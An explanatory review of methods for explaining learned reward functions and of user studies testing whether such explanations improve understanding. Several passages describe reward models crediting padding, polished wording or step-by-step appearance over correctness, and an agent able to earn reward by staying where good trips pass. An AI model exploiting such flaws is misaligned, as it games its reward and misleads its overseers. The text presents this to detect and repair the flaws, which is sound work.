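Mahmud and colleagues call a reward data-consistent if it ranks the recorded trajectories in the same order as people did. They measure ambiguity by the number of such rewards, or by the volume they fill if the weights can take any value.

People also fail to demonstrate things they care about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who guides a robot arm as it carries coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. Their model of such demonstrations gives every reward feature an attention factor β:

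probability of a trajectory ∝ exp(sum over features of β × θ × φ)

Here θ is how much the feature matters to the person and φ is its total along the trajectory. If β is zero for the laptop, the product is zero whatever θ is. The demonstrations then fit both a person who doesn't mind coffee near the laptop and one who minds but was busy with the cup. A chart with no bar for the laptop would describe the learned reward correctly but could still mislead the laptop's owner.

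### Learning a reward in the form of a tree

One way to make a learned reward readable is to restrict its form. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, fit a tree of yes-or-no tests to people's comparisons. Each test compares one variable with a threshold, and each path through the tree ends at a fixed reward. In their illustration, the state and the action are single numbers:

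- state below 0.5: reward −1
- state at least 0.5 and action below 0.6: reward 0
- state at least 0.5 and action at least 0.6: reward 1

A trajectory with three steps in the first region, two in the second and five in the third earns −3 + 0 + 5 = 2. The program builds such a tree in four stages:

1. Estimate a total score for each trajectory from the comparisons.
2. Spread each total evenly over the trajectory's steps, and give every region the average of the steps that fall in it.
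3. Split a region at the threshold that most reduces the remaining error, and repeat until the tree reaches its maximum size.
4. Undo the splits one by one, and keep the size with the lowest sum of prediction error and a penalty for each region.

The error in stage 4 comes from Thurstone's model, an alternative to Bradley-Terry that uses the normal distribution. Thurstone's model also lets the program estimate how uncertain each region's reward is. The program then prioritizes questions about trajectories that might score highly, which helps identify rewards that are too high.

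Stage 2 is a weak point because it can assign reward to a region just for appearing in good trips. Suppose a region takes up eight steps of a ten-step trip with a score of 5, and two steps of a ten-step trip with a score of −5. Its reward is (8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.3, even if nothing that happened there mattered to anyone. An agent could then earn reward by staying in a place that good trips only pass through. A reader of the tree can spot this problem, which would be much harder to find in a neural network.

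The designer chooses the variables that the tree can test, and the program sets the thresholds. A tree that tests the distance to a person is easy to follow, but one that tests the angle of a robot's third joint is not. Bewley and Lecue tried the method on four standard tasks with simulated and human feedback. Their evidence that the trees help people find faults comes from case studies in which they themselves examined the trees.

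### Comparing a trajectory with an alternative

*Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023) leaves the reward as a neural network and shows users how it scores two similar trajectories. In the example, a trajectory in which a car drives straight ahead scores 4, and one in which it swerves scores 2. A user might conclude that the reward discourages swerving, but it might equally discourage getting close to the next lane. The user would need another pair of trajectories to tell which.

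A program searches for alternatives that meet six criteria taken from research on explanations. The criterion that contributed most to making the explanations informative was validity, which in that research generally means that the alternative changes the outcome, here the reward. Wehner compared two ways of generating alternatives, and the one based on Monte Carlo tree search worked better.

Users look at the trajectories and form their own hypotheses, so nobody has to supply a vocabulary, but this also makes the method hard to test. Wehner trained a regression model on the explanations in place of people and checked how well it predicted the reward of other trajectories. The model learned a substantial part of the reward function but missed some aspects. People might learn less from the same pairs, or something different, because they get tired and may see a "swerve" where the network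 is responding to something else.

### Explanations that a person can reject

The car that learned to stop only for pedestrians with dogs needs a correction, and Mahmud and colleagues obtain it by asking people to judge explanations. Their system, REVEALE, works in rounds:

1. The program selects the most probable reward given the recordings.
2. A tester picks situations, and the program states the reward in each one and how much every feature contributes to it.
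3. The tester approves the explanation or rejects it. After a rejection, the tester either writes down the correct contributions or chooses between this explanation and one from another plausible reward.
4. The program rules out all rewards whose explanations conflict with the tester's answers, and starts again until every explanation passes.

A later summary of the work, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, includes a sample explanation for the pedestrian with dogs. The reward is −0.1, and the contributions are 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the two together and 0.1 for other objects. A tester can see the problem from the low number for dogs before the car meets a stray, even without having thought of that case.

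The designer again supplies the features. If the reward is a weighted sum of them and each feature's contribution is the reward's slope with respect to that feature, the contributions are the weights. One correct list of contributions from the tester then determines the whole reward, but a tester who can write that list could have written the reward directly. Having the tester choose between two explanations is more realistic. Mahmud and colleagues calculate that removing x% of the ambiguity takes log₂(1 ÷ (1 − x/100)) choices between randomly generated explanations, which rounds up to four choices for 90% and seven for 99%.

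The program is fast, but it assigns a probability of zero to every reward that conflicts with an answer, so one careless choice can permanently eliminate the intended reward. Mahmud and colleagues describe a softer version for rewards that aren't weighted sums. The type of chart also matters. A saliency map shows the size of each contribution but not its sign, so a tester can't see whether a dog counts for or against stopping.

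In five small test domains, the corrected rewards ranked unseen trajectories more accurately than rewards learned from the recordings alone, and the resulting policies mostly stayed further from risky areas. These results describe the reward after the tester's feedback, but don't show how often real people would recognise a wrong explanation.

### Robots that name what they are unsure about

REVEALE relies on a tester to notice a gap. Merker and colleagues instead have the robot look for gaps in its own training data. Their robot compares demonstrations and looks for features that vary a lot, which suggests that the person wasn't paying attention to them. A person who is keeping a cup upright, for example, will hold it at nearly the same angle each time. Simulated demonstrations show how much each feature normally varies when the demonstrator pays attention to it and when they don't. A feature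 also varies widely if people are indifferent to it, so a language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. If the language model removes one that matters, the robot won't ask about it.

The robot then tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. Afterwards, the program fits one reward to both sets of demonstrations, with different attention factors so that it relies on the first set for the features people handled consistently and on the second set for the feature the robot named.

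Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm and a mug. The researchers told them all four goals: the mug should stay level and low over the table, and the arm should keep its distance from the laptop and from anyone nearby. Everyone gave demonstrations under three conditions:

| Before the demonstrations | Change in reward quality | Workload | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
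| The robot shows its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| The robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Reward quality here is the true reward of the trajectories with the highest learned reward, as a fraction of the range of true rewards across all test trajectories. Naming the feature improved reward quality by about 2% of that range, while the other conditions made it slightly worse. The differences in workload and preference were not significant. Some participants who preferred watching the robot said that repairing a concrete path was easier than starting from an abstract description.

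Much of the gain depended on how the program used the new demonstrations. When it treated them like the old ones, naming the feature led to a change of −0.017, no better than in the other conditions. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. But the explanation did lead people to let the other features vary more, and nearly all reported emphasising the named feature. When people watched the robot's behaviour instead, they often picked the wrong feature. The explanation also gives a reason to assume that people attended to the named feature, which the weighting requires.

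In a second study, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026, *Asking Smarter Questions*) have the robot show people two trajectories and ask which is better, instead of asking for demonstrations. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have almost no weight. It then picks the pair of trajectories it expects to learn most from, usually a pair that differs in a neglected feature. Before each question, it names that feature and asks people to focus on it.

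Twelve participants each answered ten questions for each of two tasks in four conditions, with and without the corrected starting point and with and without the explanation. Both additions significantly improved the learned reward, and each worked better with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, clarified their purpose, and reduced workload. They did not significantly increase participants' sense that they could express what the robot needed to learn, and the final rankings showed no significant preference. Participants reported far less physical demand than the people who had guided the arm by hand (3.8 against 31.7), but overall workload did not differ significantly.

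In simulations where only one feature was neglected, questions with an explanation improved the reward at first and then made it worse. Someone who attends only to the distance from a person reveals that more distance is better, but not how much tilting of the cup they would accept in exchange. Each answer increases the weight for distance, and the other weights shrink because the method limits the overall size of the weights. Some participants sensed this problem, with one unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest and another preferring to balance them all. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested when to do so.

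In both studies the robot always named the right feature, because the researchers supplied it. The results therefore apply to correct explanations, and a robot that named the wrong feature would draw people's attention away from the problem. The designer chose the list of features the robot could name, and participants could not add to it. Neither study tested whether people could predict the robot's behaviour afterwards.

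### Reward models with named objectives

For language models there is seldom a list of measured features to start from. ArmoRM, an open reward model released in 2024, builds named parts into the network. As Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes it, ArmoRM scores each answer on 19 objectives, and a second component, the gate, decides from the prompt how much each objective counts:

score = sum over objectives of gate weight(prompt) × objective score(prompt, answer)

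Both answers to a prompt have the same gate weights, so a designer can compare them category by category, as with two actions. Suppose a gate assigns 0.7 to correctness and 0.3 to friendliness. If answer A leads by 1 on correctness and trails by 2 on friendliness, the weighted differences are +0.7 and −0.6, and A wins by 0.1. For a prompt from someone in distress, the gate might reverse the weights, and then A would lose by 1.1. The objective scores are the same in both cases, so an explanation has to include the gate weights too.

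The vocabulary comes from annotated training data, and so from whoever designed the rating scales. A label doesn't guarantee that the network learned what the label describes. Nadaf's library offers a way to check. The last step of a typical reward model multiplies the network's internal activations by a fixed list of weights, which Nadaf calls the reward direction. The library estimates a direction for a concept, such as confidence, from pairs of texts that differ in it. It then computes the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are unrelated. Nadaf compared ArmoRM with Skywork, a reward model that has a single output and no named objectives:

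| Concept | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 0.074 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | −0.052 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.080 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.047 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.062 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.080 |

ArmoRM has no single reward direction, so the library uses the average of its 19 objectives, although the gate weights them differently for every prompt. An objective could match a concept closely even if the average does not, so ArmoRM's results don't show that named objectives make a reward model harder to interpret. The library can also return the 19 directions separately, and comparing each with the concept it is named after would be a fairer test. Skywork's numbers also call for caution, because confidence and hedging are nearly opposites, yet both align with its reward about equally well. The two directions may have something in common that isn't reflected in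 their names.

Nadaf also added each concept's direction to the activations and measured the change in score. Adding one unit of the agreement direction raised Skywork's score by about 1, while no concept raised ArmoRM's by more than 0.008 per unit. Much of this gap comes from the models' different scoring scales, because the scores of two answers typically differ by 4 to 10 points in Skywork and by 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM.

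In another experiment, Nadaf tested whether a chart of contributions shows which parts of a network a score depends on. The library can split a score exactly into contributions from 64 parts of the network. Nadaf swapped each part's activations between a better and a worse answer and measured the effect on the score. The contributions did not predict these effects, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. For one pair of answers in Skywork, the last layers contributed most, but swapping activations in the first layers had by far the largest effect. The experiment covered only three pairs per model, but it is a good reason to test a proposed cause by changing it.

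### Finding the parts without labels

Annotating answers on 19 scales is expensive, and some researchers instead have the model learn the parts of the reward from ordinary comparisons. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) use a reward model with several small scoring units, called experts, and a router that weights them according to the prompt in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*. Its formula is the same as ArmoRM's, but the researchers don't specify what each expert should score.

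When such a model was trained in the usual way, its experts did not clearly specialise. The router gave them all nearly equal weight, and their scores were strongly correlated. Wang and colleagues added three terms to the training objective. The first rewards the router for relying on few experts per prompt, the second rewards it for using all of them across many prompts, and the third penalises experts whose scores correlate. On questions from four areas (academic, professional, cooking and fiction), the share of the prompts that most activated an expert that came from its main area rose from 61% to 85%. Accuracy in predicting people's choices fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

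On a larger and more varied dataset, a language model read the 20 prompts that most activated each expert and wrote a description, such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". The descriptions correlated with the router's behaviour at 0.38 on average, compared with 0.29 for the ordinary model. Five people also rated the prompts and descriptions, and found the patterns in the new model the most coherent.

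Wang and colleagues also tested the experts' roles by changing their weights, using data in which each comparison has a known criterion, such as clarity or creativity. For a given criterion, they raised the weight of the expert most associated with it. Giving that expert full weight corrected more than 60% of the choices that the model had got wrong without it. Raising the weight of a random expert also changed many choices, so only part of the effect is evidence for the descriptions.

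A more basic limit is that the descriptions cover which prompts an expert handles, but not which qualities of an answer it rewards. A user who learns that the mathematics expert scored answer A higher still doesn't know whether that was for its correct result, neat layout or length. The experts are more useful for adapting a reward to a user. With 50 examples of a new criterion, retraining only the router raised accuracy by 26 points to 72%, while the ordinary version gained 10 points and ARMORM's accuracy hardly changed.

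Sparse autoencoders are another way to find parts without labels. They re-express a network's activations as a small number of active features drawn from a large set, and a language model then names the features. Wang and colleagues object that these features may be unrelated to preferences, because a separate training process finds them. In their comparison, two reward models of this kind predicted people's choices less accurately (76% and 60%, against 84% for the expert model), and their descriptions fitted less well.

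### Testing a reason by editing the answer

A reason for preferring one answer is easier to test than the description of an expert, because someone can edit the answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to propose reasons in plain words. It reads a prompt and two answers and names behaviours that are more pronounced in the answer with the higher score. Each reason then goes through the same test:

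1. A second language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and changes as little else as possible.
2. It removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring answer in the same way.
3. The reward model scores both edited answers.
4. The reason passes if the first score has risen and the second has fallen.

One prompt asked why cattle can fly. The proposed reason the better answer scored higher was that it responds directly before giving context. When the worse answer began with a plain statement that cattle cannot fly, its score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. When the better answer put that statement at the end, its score fell from 7.06 to 5.75.

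The explainer learns from these tests. He and colleagues collect reasons that passed and reasons that failed for the same pair of answers, and train the explainer to favour the first kind. After that, it can explain a new pair without any editing. To evaluate it, they had explainers give three reasons for each of 300 new pairs and applied the test again. These are the pass rates for one reward model, FsfairX:

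| Explainer | Adding | Removing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from a fixed list of attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| RewardExplainer, best version | 65% | 59% | 48% |

Free wording did much better than the fixed list, but even the best explainer's reasons failed at least one edit about half the time. Designers should therefore test such reasons with the edits and show users only the reasons that pass.

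Passing the test isn't conclusive either, because an edit can change more than the named behaviour. In an example about waves, the reason given for the preference was that the better answer invites the user to specify the type of wave. The editing model added such an invitation to the worse answer, but it also deleted an odd question about waves on the moon. The worse answer's score rose by 2.5, and part of the rise may be due to the deletion. Removing the invitation from the better answer lowered its score by only 0.3.

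Reasons that pass can expose bad preferences. One prompt asked for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. The reward model gave 4.8 to a response that reached the wrong answer, 24, in numbered steps, and 2.4 to one that stated another wrong answer, 4, without any steps. The reason that passed most clearly was the step-by-step explanation, and removing it lowered the score by 3.6. On this prompt, the reward model gave substantial credit for appearing to work out the answer.

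He and colleagues also used the reasons to repair reward models. They identified six suspicious preferences, including those for padding, polished wording and repetition of the user's details. They then rewrote rejected answers to include these features and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better answer. On a benchmark of such tricks, this raised FsfairX's score from 70.2% to 77.8%. Training on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 74.8%.

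Language models supplied the vocabulary, made the edits and rated the quality of the explanations. The edits actually intervene on the reward model's input. These measures don't test whether people understand a reward model better after reading such explanations.

### Tracing a bad answer to its training data

A developer who finds a bad answer with a high reward may want to know where the reward model learned to like it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, answer with a list of human comparisons from the training data. Their method represents an answer by the activations in the reward model's last layer, φ, and a comparison by the difference between the activations of the preferred and rejected answers. It then looks for a weighted average of comparisons that reproduces the bad answer:

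φ(bad answer) = sum over comparisons of share × (φ(preferred) − φ(rejected))

The shares are positive and add up to 1. Because the last step of the reward model is a weighted sum, the same shares also account for the score. If three comparisons have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their preferred answers lead by 4, 3 and 1 points, the bad answer's score is 2 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 3.1. Many combinations may match, so the program starts with the most similar comparison and adds the next most similar until an exact match is possible. If no combination matches exactly, the program explains the closest point that a combination can reach.

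This explanation needs no vocabulary, but the developer has to read the comparisons and work out what they have in common. The equation also treats one answer's score as if it were the difference between two answers' scores. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores, so changing it could change the list without changing the reward model's choices.

To test the lists, Liu and colleagues reversed the training on the listed comparisons, so that the reward model partly unlearned them, and then trained the language model further on the prompts that had produced bad answers. On those prompts, automatic judges preferred the new answers to the old ones 69% to 81% of the time. The advantage was smaller across all 500 prompts from which Liu and colleagues had picked out the bad answers, which suggests that some good answers got slightly worse. These figures combine the effect of unlearning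 the right comparisons with that of the additional training. To separate the two effects, a developer could unlearn the same number of randomly chosen comparisons and train the language model in the same way.

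## Testing whether users have understood

The checks described so far mostly compare an explanation with the agent. They show whether the category values match the rewards that arrive, or whether a classifier detects a trap. But an accurate explanation can still mislead its reader, and only a test with people can reveal that. Towers and colleagues note that just 16 of the 74 papers in one survey of the field included a user study. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) write in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers who do run such studies commonly ask participants for their opinions of the explanation, which can't show whether it helps anyone do anything.

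### Choosing a task

A test needs a question with a known right answer. For the delivery robot, a researcher could set the building manager any of these tasks:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Describe the agent | How does the robot decide which way to go? |
| Predict its action | The lobby is crowded today. Which route will it take? |
| Rank its priorities | Does it care more about saving battery or about not bumping into people? |
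| Identify its goal | Which of these four aims is it pursuing? |
| Demonstrate | Draw the best trip, given what the robot's reward favours. |

Asking users to describe the agent in their own words lets them mention things the researcher never thought to ask about, but someone has to mark each answer. Predictions of the agent's next action are easy to mark, because the researcher only has to run the agent. However, Gyevnar and Towers warn that people may guess the next action easily, and that one action reveals little about an agent that takes thousands of them. Prediction also can't be used to test explanations that state the next action. Asking users to identify the agent's goal tests their understanding of its longer-term behaviour, but the researcher has to train several agents on different rewards.

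They also suggest asking what would have to change for the agent to act differently. The delivery robot switches to the corridor once about 55% of lobby crossings end in a bump. A manager who can estimate that figure understands the trade-off much better than one who knows only that bumps count against the lobby.

### Scoring a ranking and a demonstration

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use two scores from an earlier experiment, which Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, ran to validate such measures. For feature ranking, participants put a given set of reward features in order of importance. The researcher turns their order into a list of pairwise comparisons, does the same with the size of the true weights,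 and calculates

feature ranking = comparisons on both lists ÷ comparisons on at least one list

The robot's weights are 20 for a delivery, −10 for a bump and −1 for a move, so the true ranking by size of weight is delivery, bumps, moves. Suppose the manager ranks delivery first, moves second and bumps third. Two of the manager's three pairwise comparisons are right. The score divides those two by the number of different comparisons in the two rankings, which is four because "moves over bumps" is only in the manager's and "bumps over moves" is only in the true one. The result is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, lower than the two thirds that the manager would get for the share of comparisons that are right. Someone who orders three features at random scores 0.4 on average.

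For best demonstration, participants carry out the task as well as they can according to the reward they have understood, for example by drawing a path across a grid. The score compares the true reward R of their trip with the best and worst possible:

best demonstration = 1 − (R(best) − R(user's)) ÷ (R(best) − R(worst))

At the depot, the lobby is worth 13.4 and the corridor 11.14. If the worst possible trip is worth −10, a manager who draws the corridor scores 1 − 2.26 ÷ 23.4 = 0.90. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* uses an older version of the formula that divides by R(best) alone, which gives worse trips higher scores when every trip loses reward. If the best trip is worth −2 and the user's is worth −4, the user scores 2, twice the score for a perfect answer.

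The two scores can differ for the same person, as the factor analysis in Sanneman's thesis suggests. A manager who thinks a bump is only twice as bad as a move gets a perfect feature ranking score, because the order is right. But on a conference day, when 60% of crossings end in a bump, this manager would still expect the robot to cross the lobby, although it takes the corridor. The mistake barely lowers the best demonstration score. The lobby route is worth 10.7 that day, so drawing it scores 0.98. That is a fair measure of how much reward the manager's route would lose, but the manager wanted to know which way the robot would go.

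### Describing and predicting a strategy-game agent

Anderson and colleagues tested both description and prediction. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course and gave each a two-hour laboratory session. The agent had to attack one of four quadrants of a map at each of 14 decisions. Participants first predicted its target, then saw what it did. Three groups also saw an explanation, which was reward bars for one group, saliency maps for another and both for the third. Saliency maps use brighter colours to show what affects the agent's predictions. A control group saw only the game and the score.

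After the last decision, participants described how the agent worked. The researchers marked the descriptions against a rubric that gave a quarter of the score for each of four basic points, added a little for subtleties and deducted a little for errors. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005), but people who had seen only one did not. Participants who had seen bars, with or without maps, scored higher than the rest (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for maps was not significant (p = 0.086). This suggests that the bars contributed more, although the group who had seen bars includes the people who saw both.

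The rubric may have slightly favoured people who saw the bars. One of its basic points was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and 36 of the 46 people who said so had seen bars. The tutorial had introduced the bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future", so some of these people may have been repeating the tutorial.

That can't explain the most interesting finding, which is that all eight participants who noticed the agent's unfounded fear of harming its allies had seen bars. If about half of the participants saw bars, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 256. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the researchers singled out this observation from 18 types of remark after the fact. Still, the fear was practically invisible in the agent's play, and a developer looking for faults would want to discover this kind of problem, though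 most people who saw the bars did not notice it.

The prediction results were much less consistent. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and the best explanation varied from one decision to the next. At four decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any help. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. Everyone who had only bars got one of these two wrong, apparently because the bars didn't show how much the agent's own health mattered. At another decision, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere and left a friend in danger. Most people expected it to rescue the friend, and about two thirds of those who predicted correctly had seen bars.

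The people with both explanations described the agent best but struggled most to use their knowledge under a time limit. At three decisions, they did worst and the control group did best. A control participant solved one of these with the simple rule that the agent attacks the enemy with the least health, while people with both explanations tried to take everything they had seen into account. At every decision, the extra time they needed was more than the extra time for bars and the extra time for maps added together. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

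### Ranking the priorities of drivers and Pacmans

Septon and colleagues tested 127 people on four highway agents and 159 others on three Ms. Pacman agents. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent preferred or answered "both the same". They saw either important moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or randomly sampled moments, shown either as short videos or as still images with reward bars.

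The groups with bars ranked the priorities significantly better in both games. The p-values were between 0.014 and 0.018 for the highway and below 0.001 for Ms. Pacman. HIGHLIGHTS beat random moments only in Ms. Pacman, and only among people without bars. Choosing the moments well added nothing significant for people who had bars, but it may have helped when two priorities were close. One highway agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and these are the shares of people who ranked the two correctly:

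| | Random moments | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 18% | 26% |
| Still images with bars | 44% | 55% |

The people who saw bars did better than those who saw video, even though they didn't see the seconds before and after each moment. However, the study can't show what bars would add to a video, because no group saw both.

Amitai and colleagues filled this gap on the highway. In their first study, each of 115 people saw one kind of explanation for all three agents. In the second, 49 people saw a different kind for each agent. COViz is the method that shows the agent's real future beside the one that its second choice would have led to. Accuracy is the share of priority questions answered correctly, and satisfaction is on a scale from 1 to 7:

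| Explanation | Accuracy, study 1 | Accuracy, study 2 | Satisfaction, study 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary video only | 0.31 | not tested | 5.40 |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 | 5.06 |
| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 | 5.29 |

The combination was significantly better than everything else in both studies, while COViz and the bars did not differ significantly from each other. Practice could explain part of the advantage in the second study, because participants always saw the combination last, but the same difference appeared in the first study, which did not have this problem.

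A different flaw affects both. People who saw only bars saw them just for the action the agent chose, while people who saw the combination also got bars for the alternative, so they could subtract one set from the other, as in a reward difference explanation. The extra bars may account for some or even most of the improvement. A group with bars for both actions and no video would have separated the effect of the extra bars from that of the video.

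The paper also describes one agent inconsistently. In its reward table, Agent 1 gets its largest reward for driving in the right lane (8, versus 3 for changing lanes), but the discussion of the results gives changing lanes as its first preference. That description fits Agent 3, so this may be a simple mistake. The same mistake in an answer key would cause correct answers to be marked wrong, so anyone who repeats the study should check the key first.

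### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues gave 100 people a harder problem. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents, each with a single goal: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as quickly as possible. In each question, participants saw one situation with an explanation and picked which of the four goals the agent had. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

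| Explanation | Accuracy | Accuracy when "very confident" | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of rewards expected over 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

Only the video was clearly better than guessing for all four goals. The chart of expected rewards came second largely because of the agent whose goal was to lose a life. Its rewards were the only negative ones, so participants could recognise it by the minus sign, and they did so half the time. With the chart, they identified the other three goals about 30% of the time on average. The next-action sentence did well only for the goal of surviving (46.5%), but participants chose "survive" more often than any other answer whatever the agent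 was doing. An average over all goals would hide both effects, so a report on such a test should also show which wrong answers people chose.

The result shows how little people may learn from the two kinds of explanation that focus on the next action. It isn't evidence against reward bars, because none of the four explanations included them. Three of the four agents also had only one source of reward, so bars would have given people little to compare.

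*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) applies a similar test to the objectives that a language model picks up in training. Twenty people read four prompts with the model's responses and chose the objective behind them from four descriptions. A language model wrote the three wrong descriptions after reading the same responses, which made them plausible. Half of the 400 judgements used examples that the method had selected, and half used random ones. Comparing the two shows whether the selection helps, whereas scoring above the 25% expected by chance might only mean that the wrong answers were easy to rule out.

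### Feeling informed and being right

In Amitai and colleagues' first study, participants who saw only a summary video reported the highest average satisfaction but had the lowest accuracy. The differences in satisfaction were not significant, so the ratings did not reveal that one group was right twice as often as another. When the second study asked participants to rank the explanations, 57% put COViz first and 53% put the combination last, although the combination had helped them most. One participant called it "too confusing for me". The researchers suspect mental overload, which would fit the time pressure in the strategy game.

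In Septon and colleagues' Ms. Pacman study, people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos were about as satisfied as people who saw reward bars, but much less accurate. Towers and colleagues' participants rated their understanding almost equally for the training video and the next-action sentence, although their accuracy with the two differed by 24 points. With the next-action sentence, very confident participants did worse than average. An operator relying on such an explanation would be most likely to act on it when it had misled them.

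Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, examined this gap under tighter control. Their 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would sort line charts into two classes. The AI was not a reinforcement learning agent, but the researchers knew exactly which part of each chart determined its answer and could decide how accurately the explanation highlighted that part:

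| Overlap with the true region | Prediction accuracy | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so in the lower two groups more than a third of people felt they understood an AI that their group predicted barely better than by guessing. Ratings had a weak to moderate correlation with accuracy when the explanation was fully correct, and mostly no correlation when overlap was 85% or less. In practice, users can't tell whether an explanation is fully correct, so they can't tell when to trust their sense of understanding.

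Good predictions didn't prove understanding in this experiment. Of the 23 people in the fully correct group who predicted at least 80% of the answers, 12 named the pattern the AI used, nine named a wrong one and two found none. The other 11 may have learned to read the highlighting without working out the rule, or they may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words.

Researchers still use ratings as evidence of understanding. *CausalXRL* (2026) asked participants whether the explanations helped them understand the agents, satisfied them and contained enough information. It concluded from the high average ratings that participants found the explanations highly effective. That may well be how they felt, but the ratings don't test what they understood. *ReShap* (2026) has participants work out an agent's action from a readable version of its policy, which tests whether they can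 follow the explanation. Its other task asks how much they trust the agents in gameplay clips, but more trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. Neither task tests whether participants know which trade-offs the agent would make.

### Tests that favour an explanation

Septon and colleagues suggest that reward bars may have been "too suited" to their task. The chart has one bar per reward, and participants have to say which of two rewards matters more, so they can answer by comparing two bars' heights. This takes some skill, since the heights change from one situation to the next, but participants don't need to know how the agent will behave. Goal identification favours videos in a similar way, because Towers and colleagues deliberately chose goals that lead to visibly different play.

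The answer key for Ms. Pacman is a more serious problem, because Septon and colleagues based it partly on the agents' Q-values, which the bars also display. In the key, one agent valued normal pills and ghosts equally, although its weighted reward was 0.01 for a pill and at least 0.2 for a ghost. Participants who saw two bars of similar height could see why "both the same" was correct, while those who saw a video would have had to infer it from how the agent moved. The comparison therefore partly measures whether participants were shown the values behind the answer key, so the very low p-values for Ms. Pacman deserve less weight than they seem to.

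Even with this help, people did badly on the agent whose predictions put ghosts only slightly ahead of normal pills. Across the four groups, 12% to 31% of people ranked ghosts higher, while guessing among three answers would give 33%.

The correct answers in the highway studies were based on the rewards the designers had set, so they didn't come directly from the bars. But the agents in both studies learned with HRA-style training, which estimates each category as if the agent pursued that reward alone. The bars can therefore match the reward table more closely than the agent's behaviour does. Septon and colleagues' "Good Citizen" agent earned 8 for being in the right lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. If a lane change takes one step, leaving the right lane and returning earns 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 over two steps, while staying earns 16. The agent should stay, collecting almost nothing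 for lane changes and perhaps more for speed. A correct forecast could therefore show a taller bar for speed than for lane changes. HRA estimates the lane-change bar as if the agent will keep changing lanes, which makes the bars fit the answer the researchers counted as right.

People may still have learned the weights from the bars, which would help a user who has to adjust the reward. But a passenger who wants to predict what the car will do over the next kilometre might have learned the wrong thing, even with full marks on the test.

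Ranking questions also can't test whether users understand preferences that the chart omits. The highway agents received a reward of −3 for a crash, but the reward decomposition covered only the three positive rewards. Participants therefore never had to say whether the car would risk a crash to go faster, which most passengers would want to know first.

### A protocol for a fairer test

The following procedure avoids most of these faults. It is written for a designer who wants to know whether reward bars help building managers predict what the delivery robot will do, but it would work for other explanations too.

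1. **Start from the user's decision.** The manager has to decide whether to close the lobby during a conference, so the main question should be which route the robot will take on a crowded day. If the user is a developer who has to find a fault, the test should contain a fault. Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, tested a display of category values and selected moments with 54 software engineers. They measured performance on tasks separately from how useful the engineers found it.

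2. **Take the right answers from the agent's behaviour.** Run the robot many times in each test situation, record its choices, and fix the answer key before anyone looks at the bars. For a question about weights, use the reward code, and tell participants that the question is about weights. "Cares about more" can mean either.

3. **Check the bars first.** Compare the category values with the rewards that arrive in simulation, for rejected actions as well as chosen ones. Agents trained with HRA will often fail this check. If the values are wrong, the study will measure how well people read a misleading chart.

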